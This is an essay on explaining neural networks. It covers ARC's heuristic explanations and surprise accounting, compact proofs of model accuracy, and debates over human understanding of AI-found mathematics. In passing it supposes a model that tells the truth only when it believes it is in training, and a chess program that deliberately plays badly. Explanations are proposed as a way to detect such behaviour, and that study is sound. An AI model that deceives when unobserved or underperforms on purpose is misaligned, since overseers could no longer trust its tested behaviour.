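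The explanation must also be specific enough for its purpose. If a model predicts that a camera will show a face, that may be based on a prediction that a person will stand there or that someone will tamper with the camera. An explanation that fits both cases would not help a program detect tampering.

### Heuristic explanations

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that mathematical proofs are too strict to use as explanations of large networks, even when the explanation is for an algorithm, because a proof has to cover every way a network's parts could interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question.

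People often accept arguments weaker than proofs in mathematics. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but nobody has found a pattern in them either, so the best guess is that one in ten is a zero, as if the digits were random. A heuristic explanation similarly assumes that the parts of a calculation are unrelated except where someone has pointed out a connection, and gives a best estimate on that basis. Unlike the conclusion of a proof, the estimate may change when someone points out another connection.

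Researchers already reason like this about networks. When they find that a curve-detecting neuron strongly activates a later neuron, they conclude that the later one detects curves too. To prove it, they would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the first one's effect, but in practice they assume there isn't one unless they have found it. This assumption is riskier if someone has deliberately hidden a fault in the network. That is one reason ARC wants to build the explanation during training, when a program can follow how each part forms.

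### Surprise accounting

Without readers to judge them, heuristic explanations need some other measure of quality. ARC uses "surprise accounting", which counts surprise in bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation is roughly the number of yes-or-no facts about the network that it relies on but doesn't explain. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who has the explanation. An explanation is better when the sum of these two surprises is lower.

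ARC illustrates this with a circuit that takes eight inputs, each true or false. An AND gate outputs "true" if both of its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's top and bottom halves each have seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates. Both halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The arrangement looks random, yet the circuit seems to output "true" whatever the inputs are.

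Eight binary inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, so 256 "true" outputs in a row have a surprise of 256 bits.

The final gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three of the four combinations of two inputs. Each "true" therefore has a surprise of log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. Noticing that the gate is an OR rather than an AND adds 1 bit, so the total for 256 "true" outputs is 1 + 256 × 0.415, or about 107.25 bits.

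**The NOT gates.** Every connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate, so the partners always carry opposite values and their correlation is −1. In later layers, either both partners have a NOT gate or neither does. The opposition remains if a pair of connections passes through one AND and one OR, and disappears if both gates are of the same kind. The explanation doesn't yet include any pattern in the AND and OR gates, so they count as random, and the correlation halves with each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125. The two inputs to the last gate are therefore slightly more likely to differ than two coin tosses, which raises the probability of "true" to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The remaining surprise falls to about 91.17 bits. But the pattern covers 15 pairs of connections and adds 15 bits to the explanation,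 so the total is about 107.17, almost the same as before.

Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is equivalent to "not A or not B", so swapping the gates and reversing the inputs reverses the output. One half of the circuit therefore always outputs "true", and so does the final OR. The seven pairs of gates add 7 bits, and no surprise remains.

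| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the complete explanation depends on it. A program that kept only observations with a large immediate benefit might discard the pattern.

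Nobody should expect to do better than 23 bits here, because ARC made the circuit by choosing the top half at random and joining it to its own negation. For a trained network, ARC proposes comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to look for a better explanation.

This measure does not depend on whether anyone understands the explanation. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation as long as no other explanation has a lower total. But people still have to decide what to count. Noticing the final OR adds 1 bit because the only alternative was an AND. If the designer had been choosing among eight kinds of gate, it would have added 3 bits. The alternatives are obvious for a circuit but much less so for billions of numerical weights.

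### Shorter proofs and better understanding

Experiments with proofs suggest that researchers can measure understanding of trained networks, too, without asking people whether they feel they understand them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network that underlies language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

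The researchers worked out that these networks give much more weight to larger numbers and then copy the number with the most weight. They used this to design 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy, which is a figure that the accuracy must equal or exceed. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to carry it out.

| What the proof uses | Average accuracy it guarantees | Operations | Numbers left unexplained |
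|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside of the network | 99.92% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| How the calculation divides into separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| How each path works as well | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |

A proof that uses nothing about the inside of the network has to try every input. The next proof uses the fact that if one of these networks correctly handles certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also correctly handle the more varied sequences related to them. This proof requires about four million times less computation and still guarantees 95.3%. The last column gives the researchers' measure of understanding, which is how many numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. Proofs that left fewer numbers unexplained tended to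 be shorter.

Gross and colleagues built the shorter proofs from their own understanding of the networks, so some link of this kind was almost bound to appear. Their comparison of proofs of the same length is more informative. Some strategies replaced part of the network with a simplified version, and these guaranteed higher accuracy for networks that the simplification fitted better. Researchers could therefore use a proof's lower bound on accuracy to test whether an account of a network is faithful, and the result would not depend on whether readers find the account convincing.

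Shorter proofs also guaranteed less, mainly because a proof must cover the worst case for whatever it leaves unexplained. Each part of a network differs slightly from its simplified version. These small errors may largely cancel out in practice, but a proof must cover the case where they all push in the same direction. Some of the strategies that needed less computation guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003% for networks that were almost always right. Gross and colleagues call the buildup of these errors a key obstacle, and they add that their proofs led to no fundamentally new insights about the networks.

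A heuristic explanation can estimate the errors instead of assuming the worst. ARC reports that Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher, wrote one for the same kind of network, and that its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the lower bounds were. They are only estimates, so a regulator who wanted a guarantee would still need a proof.

### Predicting when a model will fail

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, thinks that explanations of this kind could reveal failures that testing misses. Researchers can give the language model GPT-5.6 randomly generated mathematics problems and measure how many it solves. But, as Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, points out, they cannot work out that rate from how the model operates. Physicists and mathematicians are in a better position. If simulated billiard balls unexpectedly gather on one side of a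 table, people can eventually work out why. The argument has three premises:

1. A model succeeds in training because of particular mechanisms, which work only under certain conditions.
2. A good enough explanation of its success identifies these mechanisms and conditions.
3. Anyone, or any program, that has this information can work out how the model will do when the conditions change.

*Conclusion:* A good enough explanation of a model's success in training makes it possible to predict when the model will fail.

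Christiano's example is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. It would pass every test during training, but an explanation of its honesty would have to include that belief. The mark model is a simpler case, since an algorithm given the explanation could calculate the drop in accuracy before any patient at the second hospital was harmed.

The algorithm would also need information about the new X-rays. One researcher at ARC describes a procedure in which software monitors training, turns each structure it finds into advice for an estimating algorithm, and combines that advice with a description of the inputs the model will receive. If nobody knew that the second hospital's scanners were different, the description would be wrong, and the prediction might be too. An explanation can therefore show which kinds of distribution shift would matter, but not which will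 happen.

Christiano is betting that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than producing the behaviour. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Training now finds far more complicated patterns automatically, so perhaps a similar process could find their explanations. Christiano rates this as "less than 50-50", and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

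The odds seem reasonable given how little evidence there is. The history of mathematics may also make the second bet look better than it is, because mathematicians tend to choose problems they have some hope of solving. Training, however, selects a network's behaviour for success at a task, whether or not anyone could explain it.

Readers of Christiano's post asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like. Christiano replied that it should let an algorithm estimate how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing out the games. If the program sometimes decided not to play well, the estimate for those games would fall. But the algorithm would never output a statement that the program isn't trying, and no one could learn the rules of chess from the explanation.

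### What to explain and what to take as given

Matolcsi (2025), who worked at ARC until January 2025 and left doubting that its plans would succeed, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some of what networks do has no explanation inside them. For example, the language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American history, and within the network it is just a brute fact that one word usually follows the other. But once researchers accept some brute facts, they need a reason not to accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as another, which would leave unexplained the behavior they wanted to explain.

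A related problem is how much to explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. A theory of gravity would be a better explanation by most standards. A program that searched for the best explanation might therefore use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory before it looked for signs of deception.

Christiano replied to Matolcsi in 2026 that ARC now plans to explain everything a network computes and to take only facts about the data as given. One simple fact about the data is that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a program that selects for simple facts wouldn't take it as given. ARC also wants a single explanation of the whole network, from which an algorithm could answer many questions, so ARC no longer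 has to decide in advance which behaviour to explain.

This answers the objection in principle, because it gives a reason to treat the two facts differently. Christiano acknowledges that it also makes ARC's first task larger. Matolcsi had already found it daunting to explain all of a model's abilities, and nobody has yet shown how to separate what a large model has learned about the world from what it computes.

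### How far the methods are from large models

ARC now judges its methods by comparing them with sampling. Running a network 1/ε² times and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of ε² × Var, where Var is the variance of the network's output. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that an algorithm can use to do at least as well in about the same computing time. The paper calls this the "matching sampling principle". ARC expects such an algorithm to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure.

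The algorithm must be "mechanistic", meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition, but gives an example. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, and then 100 test runs all produce 1. A tester would infer that the average is probably close to 1. A mechanistic algorithm would count only those 100 inputs as producing 1, and would keep estimating 0 for the rest until further analysis of the network's structure justified a change. The tester can learn that the outputs must have some reason without learning what it is, as people do when they rely on a model because of its track record.

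So far researchers have managed this only in very limited cases. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family has to find the second-largest number in a list:

- *10 parameters, lists of two numbers.* The network is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC explained its accuracy with a total surprise of about 40 bits and considers this a full understanding.
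- *32 parameters, lists of three numbers.* The network is right 98.5% of the time, and ARC thinks it more or less understands why.
- *432 parameters, lists of ten numbers.* The network is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, and even used what it had learned to design a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But it could not turn these findings into an adequate estimate of the original network's accuracy.

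A network with a trillion parameters is about 30 billion times the size of the largest one that ARC more or less understands. People also did much of this analysis by hand, whereas ARC wants an algorithm to do it. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), a talk from August, was still about networks with dozens to hundreds of parameters.

Results are better for untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights from those weights, without running the networks. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate some probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect, with less than 30% error.

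These are real gains over sampling, and rare events are where ARC most needs them. But the method relies on the weights being random. Training creates structure that the algorithm would have to track, and the explanation is supposed to help with that. These methods also break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, a platform that ran a public contest with ARC in 2026 to improve them. The contest also used random networks. The results show that analyzing a network's weights can sometimes reveal more than sampling its outputs, but they don't show that anyone can find a usable explanation of a trained network of practical size.

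### Facts in the world or understanding in someone's mind

Philosophers disagree about whether something nobody could understand would be an explanation. On the ontic conception, explanations are facts in the world. Wesley Salmon, who gave the view its name, held that to explain an event is to show how it fits into the world's causal structure. In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, Carl Craver judges a description of an event by whether it gets the mechanism behind the event right.

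*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies a version of this view to AI. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that has learned to handle new cases contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of its internal representations and the calculations it performs on them. A researcher's account is "explanatorily faithful" if its intermediate steps match the network's at each layer. Giving the same outputs isn't enough, so the school method of carrying the one doesn't explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers, because the model used different steps.

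*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that studied the same task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for what was apparently the same model. Both explanations seemed valid. On the ontic conception, at most one can be right, and researchers have to look inside the model to find out which, if either. If explanations only had to satisfy their readers, it would be hard to choose between them.

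The epistemic conception ties explanation to understanding. Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand something when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. Whether a theory is intelligible depends on their skills as well as on the theory, and one sign that it is intelligible is that they can see roughly what it implies without doing the full calculation. Angela Potochnik argues that explanation is first of all a form of communication, so what counts as a good explanation depends partly on what its audience wants to know. On views like these, 175 billion numbers that no scientist could use would not explain anything.

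Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine parts of both conceptions. They want explanations to refer to real things inside the network, but they call explanations "vehicles for understanding". They point out that compressing a file doesn't usually make it easier to understand, which is a good reason not to equate a short description with a good explanation. They conjecture that people can understand the methods that networks learn, and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed otherwise. But ARC expects most of the structure in networks to be too complex for people to understand fully. This part of the disagreement is about networks rather than the meaning of "explanation", and further research could settle it.

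The choice between the two conceptions matters less to the value of explanations than it may seem. If the mechanism itself is the explanation, a hospital that buys an opaque model already has the explanation, but gains nothing from it without a description that someone or something can use. If explanation requires understanding, ARC's formal objects may need another name, but an algorithm could use them just as well.

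Someone might also say that the algorithm understands the network. With a good explanation, it could predict new cases and calculate what would have happened under different conditions, which are two signs of understanding in people. It would also meet something like de Regt's test, since it could estimate what a network does without running it. ARC's plan doesn't depend on whether this amounts to grasping anything, which is a question about minds.

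### Use without a reader

If a hospital's software withholds a score because an explanation shows that the model relied on the scanner mark, a patient may avoid a needless biopsy even though the explanation has changed nobody's beliefs or feelings. This refutes the first premise of the argument from convincing false explanations, that explanations are valuable only because of their psychological effects. The example can be hypothetical because the premise implies that such a case is impossible.

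Truth also matters here for a reason that doesn't depend on honesty. ARC noticed that an explanation could meet a first version of its matching sampling principle by stating only the network's average output, so it requires the algorithm to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. A false explanation might lead to the right answer to one question by luck, but it would probably lead to wrong answers to many others. ARC does not require the algorithm to check the explanation it receives, so a false one could still cause wrong answers, but persuasive wording could not make up for those errors.

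All of this value is still instrumental. ARC measures an explanation by whether it allows better estimates than sampling with the same amount of computation. If sampling took little enough computation, or another program caught the same errors without an explanation, the hospital would lose nothing by deleting the file.

People also choose the purposes that these explanations serve. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that even a complete account of a model's calculations would not determine which of its actions count as manipulation and which as appropriate help. Someone has to decide what the algorithm should look for. Christiano's approach allows for this, because people could specify the outcomes they want to avoid and leave the estimating to the algorithm.

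In the unread explanation case, no program opens the file either, so ARC's work gives no reason to think the file has value. Anyone who believes it does needs to argue that it has final or constitutive value. An argument that human understanding has final value would not help, because the file gives nobody any understanding.

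## Human understanding as an end in itself

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) consider an oracle that answers any question correctly but never gives a reason. Scientists could ask it for a vaccine against a new virus, the structure of an unknown protein, or a computer-checkable proof of a famous conjecture. Heidari and Mohseni think most people would use its answers, and should. But nobody could explain why the vaccine works, and if the oracle disappeared, nobody could carry on without it. They conclude that people in such a world would have knowledge but would have lost something that science exists to provide.

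The oracle meets the accuracy-first view's standard perfectly. It makes no errors for an explanation to catch, and distribution shift never affects it. If people still have a reason to want understanding, that reason must come from something other than accuracy. One possibility is that understanding is valuable for its own sake.

Even if it does, an explanation would still be a means to understanding, and people who reached the same understanding through their own experiments wouldn't need it. Its value would also depend on a psychological change in the reader, since understanding is such a change. But a reader understands only if they are right about how things depend on one another. This would explain what patients lack when they accept an honest but mistaken account of how a robot surgeon works. They may feel well informed, but they don't understand the robot.

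### Why being told is not enough

Heidari and Mohseni draw on the philosophers Jonathan Kvanvig and Duncan Pritchard for an argument with two premises:

1. Understanding is a cognitive achievement, which people can have only through their own grasp of a subject.
2. Achievements of this kind are valuable as ends, over and above the knowledge they bring.

*Conclusion:* Understanding has final value.

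Premise 1 separates understanding from knowledge, which people can get by testimony, or taking someone's word for it. If the oracle reports that there are infinitely many prime numbers, anyone with good reason to trust it then knows this. Euclid's proof also shows why it is true. Multiplying all the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that is not on the list. Someone who grasps this can also see that the number itself doesn't have to be prime. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

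In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) quote Catherine Elgin's view that grasping something partly consists in knowing how to use the information one has. A teacher can pass on every line of Euclid's proof, but the student still has to learn how to use it. Testimony can therefore help someone understand, but it isn't enough on its own.

Premise 2 is less secure. A student who takes a week to understand Euclid's proof doesn't seem to gain something better than one who understands it in two minutes with a good teacher. So the value of an achievement must come at least partly from what people grasp, not just from its difficulty, and defenders of premise 2 have to say which subjects are worth grasping.

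The best support for premise 2 is a comparison between two worlds that both have a permanent, trustworthy oracle. In the first, people only use its answers. In the second, some people also work out why the answers are correct, but everyone is just as healthy and wealthy as in the first. Many people would think the second world better. A sceptic could say that they prefer it only because they imagine the pleasure of satisfied curiosity. But people who discover that a satisfying insight was false usually think they never had what they wanted, which suggests that they wanted more than the pleasure.

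A related argument is that scientific progress requires understanding. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, so every new answer from the oracle would count as progress. Finnur Dellsén instead holds that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. Heidari and Mohseni say that, on Dellsén's account, the oracle's answers are only potential progress until people can explain, criticise and build on them. But this does not show that understanding has final value, because people might want scientific progress only for better medicine and technology.

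Darrell Rowbottom objects to any talk of "the aim of science", because only people have aims, but allows that something is a rational aim in doing science if science is more likely than any other activity to achieve it. Boge thinks understanding passes this test. The oracle strengthens Boge's case, because consulting it would be a better way than research to get correct answers, but research might still be the better way to understand them.

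### Separating final value from other reasons

Heidari and Mohseni give two other reasons to preserve human understanding. One is instrumental, because people who understand the things they rely on can foresee and correct failures. Boge and Mosig's example is scurvy. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons were an effective remedy, and from 1797 the British navy gave every sailor a daily ration. Yet the remedy kept failing for more than a century because nobody knew that boiling the juice, storing it in copper or switching to West Indian limes made it much less effective. Researchers could explain the failures only after they identified vitamin C in the early 1930s, which also led to a cheap synthetic version.

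Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. For example, an oracle could have warned the navy about copper, but only if someone had thought to ask. The argument is strong for an oracle that answers only the question it receives, but weaker for one that could also answer "What else should we know about storing lemons?" Heidari and Mohseni accept that their instrumental reason would matter less if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and shared their aims.

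The other reason is collective self-determination. People govern their world only if they can decide together what to pursue, and they cannot contest what they do not understand. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. This is a good argument for letting people choose which questions to put to the oracle, but a weaker one for understanding the answers, since citizens could vote to look for a malaria vaccine without knowing how it would work. Heidari and Mohseni use self-determination mainly to support human control over the direction of research.

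If an oracle were perfect and permanent, the main reason to understand its answers would therefore be that understanding is valuable as an end in itself. Real AI systems can fail or change, so all three reasons apply at once, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians in 2026 are already in somewhat the same position as the oracle's users. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. If the check succeeds and the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, they can be confident that a theorem is true even if none of them can follow the proof. In October, OpenAI released a large set of new results, many with proofs that Lean could check. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) puts the total at 722 papers on 372 open problems.

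Heidari and Mohseni call such a result "verified" but not yet "understood". Mathematicians understand it once they can explain its key ideas, criticise it, and reproduce and extend the argument without the machine. Someone who has checked a proof line by line may know that each step follows without seeing why the theorem holds. Heidari and Mohseni propose that papers state whether anyone can explain an AI-found result, and whether any of the paper's arguments depend on results that nobody understands.

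The idea that proofs are for understanding is much older than these systems. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed by helping people think more clearly about mathematics, not by meeting "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes Thurston as replacing the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with the question of how they advance human understanding.

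Sixteen researchers took a similar position in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. They say proofs give both the highest certainty and an understanding of why the conclusion is true. They also warn that automation could permanently destroy some of mathematicians' broader understanding of their field. One of their reasons is instrumental, since mathematicians need this understanding to use mathematics well and to come up with important new questions.

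Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, explains why mathematicians can now more easily be certain of a result without understanding it. Mathematicians have many goals, including solving problems, developing theories and training students. In the past, progress on one usually brought progress on the others, so they could treat solved problems as a rough measure of progress on all of them. Tao expects this measure to fail if AI companies optimise for it, an instance of Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target). Tao therefore breaks problem solving into five stages that mathematicians should complete: finding a solution, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, but the last two depend on people and are slow.

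Tao also thinks a proof can be too polished. People writing proofs tend to leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. As a young mathematician, Tao covered a difficult 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but he came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through such papers. This fits the claim that people must grasp something for themselves to understand it. Tao suggests that mathematicians treat a proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it.

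Twenty-five Fields Medal winners signed a declaration in September that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems but call problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A famous problem was a useful landmark because whoever solved it had usually found a new method, which others then simplified until students could learn it. Teachers, who already know the answers, likewise set problems mainly to develop their students' abilities.

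Someone who cared only about results could agree with much of this. Tao points out that many applications become possible only after mathematicians have fully digested a theory, and that AI systems learned from theories that people had digested. The claim that understanding is valuable as an end is easiest to isolate with a theorem that nobody will ever apply. Suppose a computer has verified a surprising fact about prime numbers, and ten years later a mathematician discovers why it is true. The discovery makes the theorem no more certain and has no practical use, but other mathematicians would still count it as an important contribution. They evidently value understanding as an end, although this doesn't prove that everyone else should.

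### Mathematicians who disagree

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. His *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians. At one end are those who want to solve problems and treat understanding as a means, and at the other are those who want understanding and solve problems to get it. Gowers did not want to suggest that the first group has the wrong attitude. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, seems to belong to that group. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so.

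Gowers still thinks people learn a great deal from working on a problem, even if they fail. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began writing down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences. If this is repeated enough times, the differences become constant, and the same is true of all positive whole-number powers. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, for example, have differences of 3, 5 and 7, which differ by 2. This did not prove the theorem, but it helped Gowers understand polynomials years later.

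If Gowers is right, mathematicians value other things besides understanding for their own sake, but the argument for final value doesn't require understanding to be the only one. Problem-solvers might also be as disappointed by the oracle as anyone else, because wanting to solve a problem is different from wanting it solved.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, is less worried. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding relative and "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully digested. For example, the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks verified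 machine proofs will give mathematicians more to build on.

Nguyen also points out that finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody now regrets that GPS does it for us. But engineers understand how GPS works, so the example shows that people can happily give up a skill to a machine, not that they would happily rely on a machine nobody understands. Calling understanding a luxury doesn't count against its value as an end in itself, since people often want luxuries for their own sake.

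Other critics doubt that mathematicians live up to their stated values. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the second response, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but notes that universities reward long lists of publications. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) argues that mathematicians have failed to nurture students and ideas, as they would have if understanding were their main goal. These are good reasons to reform universities, but a community can value understanding and still reward the wrong behaviour.

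### Five objections

Research into why things work may lead to deaths, because money spent explaining a drug that already works could have paid for the discovery of another. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that science must become much more productive to deal with problems such as cancer, antimicrobial resistance and climate change, and that AI is the only feasible way to achieve this. Heidari and Mohseni reply that hospitals can use a tested treatment while researchers study it, as they did with general anaesthesia for over a century. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI do the research in an emergency without anyone trying to understand it, provided that the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide democratically, researchers disclose the decision, and the results get priority for later study.

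Those who value understanding as an end in itself concede that pursuing it can mean giving up other goods. They are right, because something can be valuable for its own sake without outweighing everything else. Most societies already accept some trade-off of this kind, since governments fund astronomy and museums with money that could buy medicine. But few people would let patients die so that others could understand a cure.

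Dependence on experts raises a different problem. Most people who take a vaccine rely on others to understand it, and the philosopher Jakob Ortmann argues that relying on AI requires only established reliability. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when people rely on an expert, somebody still understands, and others can question that person. They count understanding as collective when it is spread across a community but add, following Kenneth Boyd, that a group's understanding would be empty if no member had to grasp anything. Their reply still requires some people to understand, but it makes the claim more modest, because a vaccine that only a few immunologists understood would give most people no cognitive achievement of their own.

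Heidari and Mohseni respond to the suggestion that an AI system could do the understanding for us by arguing that understanding serves human ends only when people have it. Their reply depends on the value of controlling what happens, and premise 2 is not specifically about humans. If cognitive achievements are valuable wherever they occur, an AI's might be as good as a person's. A better reply is that understanding, like friendship, is good for whoever has it. Other people's friendships don't make up for having no friends. On this view, an AI that understood physics might be an excellent teacher, but it would be no substitute for people who understood physics themselves.

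People have also lost understanding many times before. Few physicists can derive all the results that their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni answer that in the past this understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. No human could survey all the cases it checked, but Appel and Haken had designed the strategy, and people could understand both it and the program. An AI-generated proof may have no strategy that any human understands.

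This historical contrast is plausible, but whether AI will cause a lasting loss depends on how people use it. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI help later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors, without having saved a significant amount of time. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) worries that if AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions will train fewer students, and eventually too few people will be able to evaluate the AI's work.

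The objection from trivial truths is the hardest of these to answer without changing the argument. A patient scientist might come to understand why each grain of sand on a beach lies where it does. This would be a considerable cognitive achievement, but hardly anyone would think it worth having, even as an end. Heidari and Mohseni adopt Philip Kitcher's view that human interests determine which truths are significant. Premise 2 then applies only to understanding of significant subjects. Such understanding can still have final value, since something can be valuable as an end partly because of its relation to people, as Lincoln's pen is. But defenders of understanding can no longer say that it is valuable whatever it is about, and this matters a great deal for explanations of AI.

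### Understanding a model and understanding the world through it

Prime numbers and infectious diseases are plausibly significant subjects, but most explanations of AI are about a model. Philosophers of science distinguish understanding a theory or model from using it to understand a phenomenon in the world, such as scurvy. Henk de Regt and Michael Strevens hold that scientists must understand a theory or model to use it in this way. If so, scientists who use opaque models cannot achieve one of the main aims of science.

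Emily Sullivan disagrees, and thinks scientists' understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. One of Sullivan's examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated residents move house if too few of their neighbours are like them. People can use the model to learn how segregation might arise without knowing how a programmer implemented it, but they need evidence that real people choose homes in a similar way. By the same reasoning, researchers could learn about lung disease from the opaque biopsy model if they had enough evidence that the patterns it uses are connected with the disease.

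Boge and Mosig accept that such evidence is necessary but doubt that it is enough. Their counterexample is AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 known structures, so it is closely linked to good evidence, yet it does not show how a protein folds into its shape. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart offer a compromise, which Boge and Mosig largely accept. The model's predictions may give scientists some objectual understanding of proteins as a whole, but they do not explain why proteins fold as they do. Schelling's model differs because its rule about neighbours proposes a mechanism, whereas scientists cannot simply read one off AlphaFold2.

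Explanations of a model can help to fill this gap, even if they leave most of the model unexplained. Particle physicists trained a neural network to tell signals of interest from background data, and wanted to know whether it had learned certain physical quantities on its own. Adding these quantities to its training data hardly improved its performance, which collapsed when the physicists used statistical methods to remove information about the quantities. These results suggest that the network had already been using them. The physicists learned which features of the world mattered for the prediction, but not how the network represented or calculated them.

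Boge describes three ways in which scientists can get from a successful model to an understanding of a phenomenon:

- They can explain how the model makes its predictions and adopt its method themselves.
- They can find out which variables the model uses and build a separate theory that matches its predictions. For example, some researchers have turned what a network learned into a readable formula.
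- They can study the predictions directly, without explaining the model. Boge expects this to give much weaker understanding.

In the first two, an explanation of the model is a step toward explaining something else. This is why Boge treats explaining the model as only a proximate aim in science. Even when scientists explain a model just to check its reliability, Boge thinks they ultimately want reliable predictions to help them understand the world. If that understanding has final value, the explanation of the model has instrumental value. A better theory of protein folding that scientists developed without looking inside AlphaFold2 would serve them just as well.

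### Whether this gives a reason to understand a credit-scoring model

Understanding physics or number theory may be valuable for its own sake, but the same may not be true of understanding a model that a bank uses to predict whether applicants will repay their loans. Newton's laws apply to planets and falling objects everywhere, while the model's internal rules apply only to one bank's applicants, perhaps only until developers retrain it next month. Understanding those rules therefore seems to have little value in itself.

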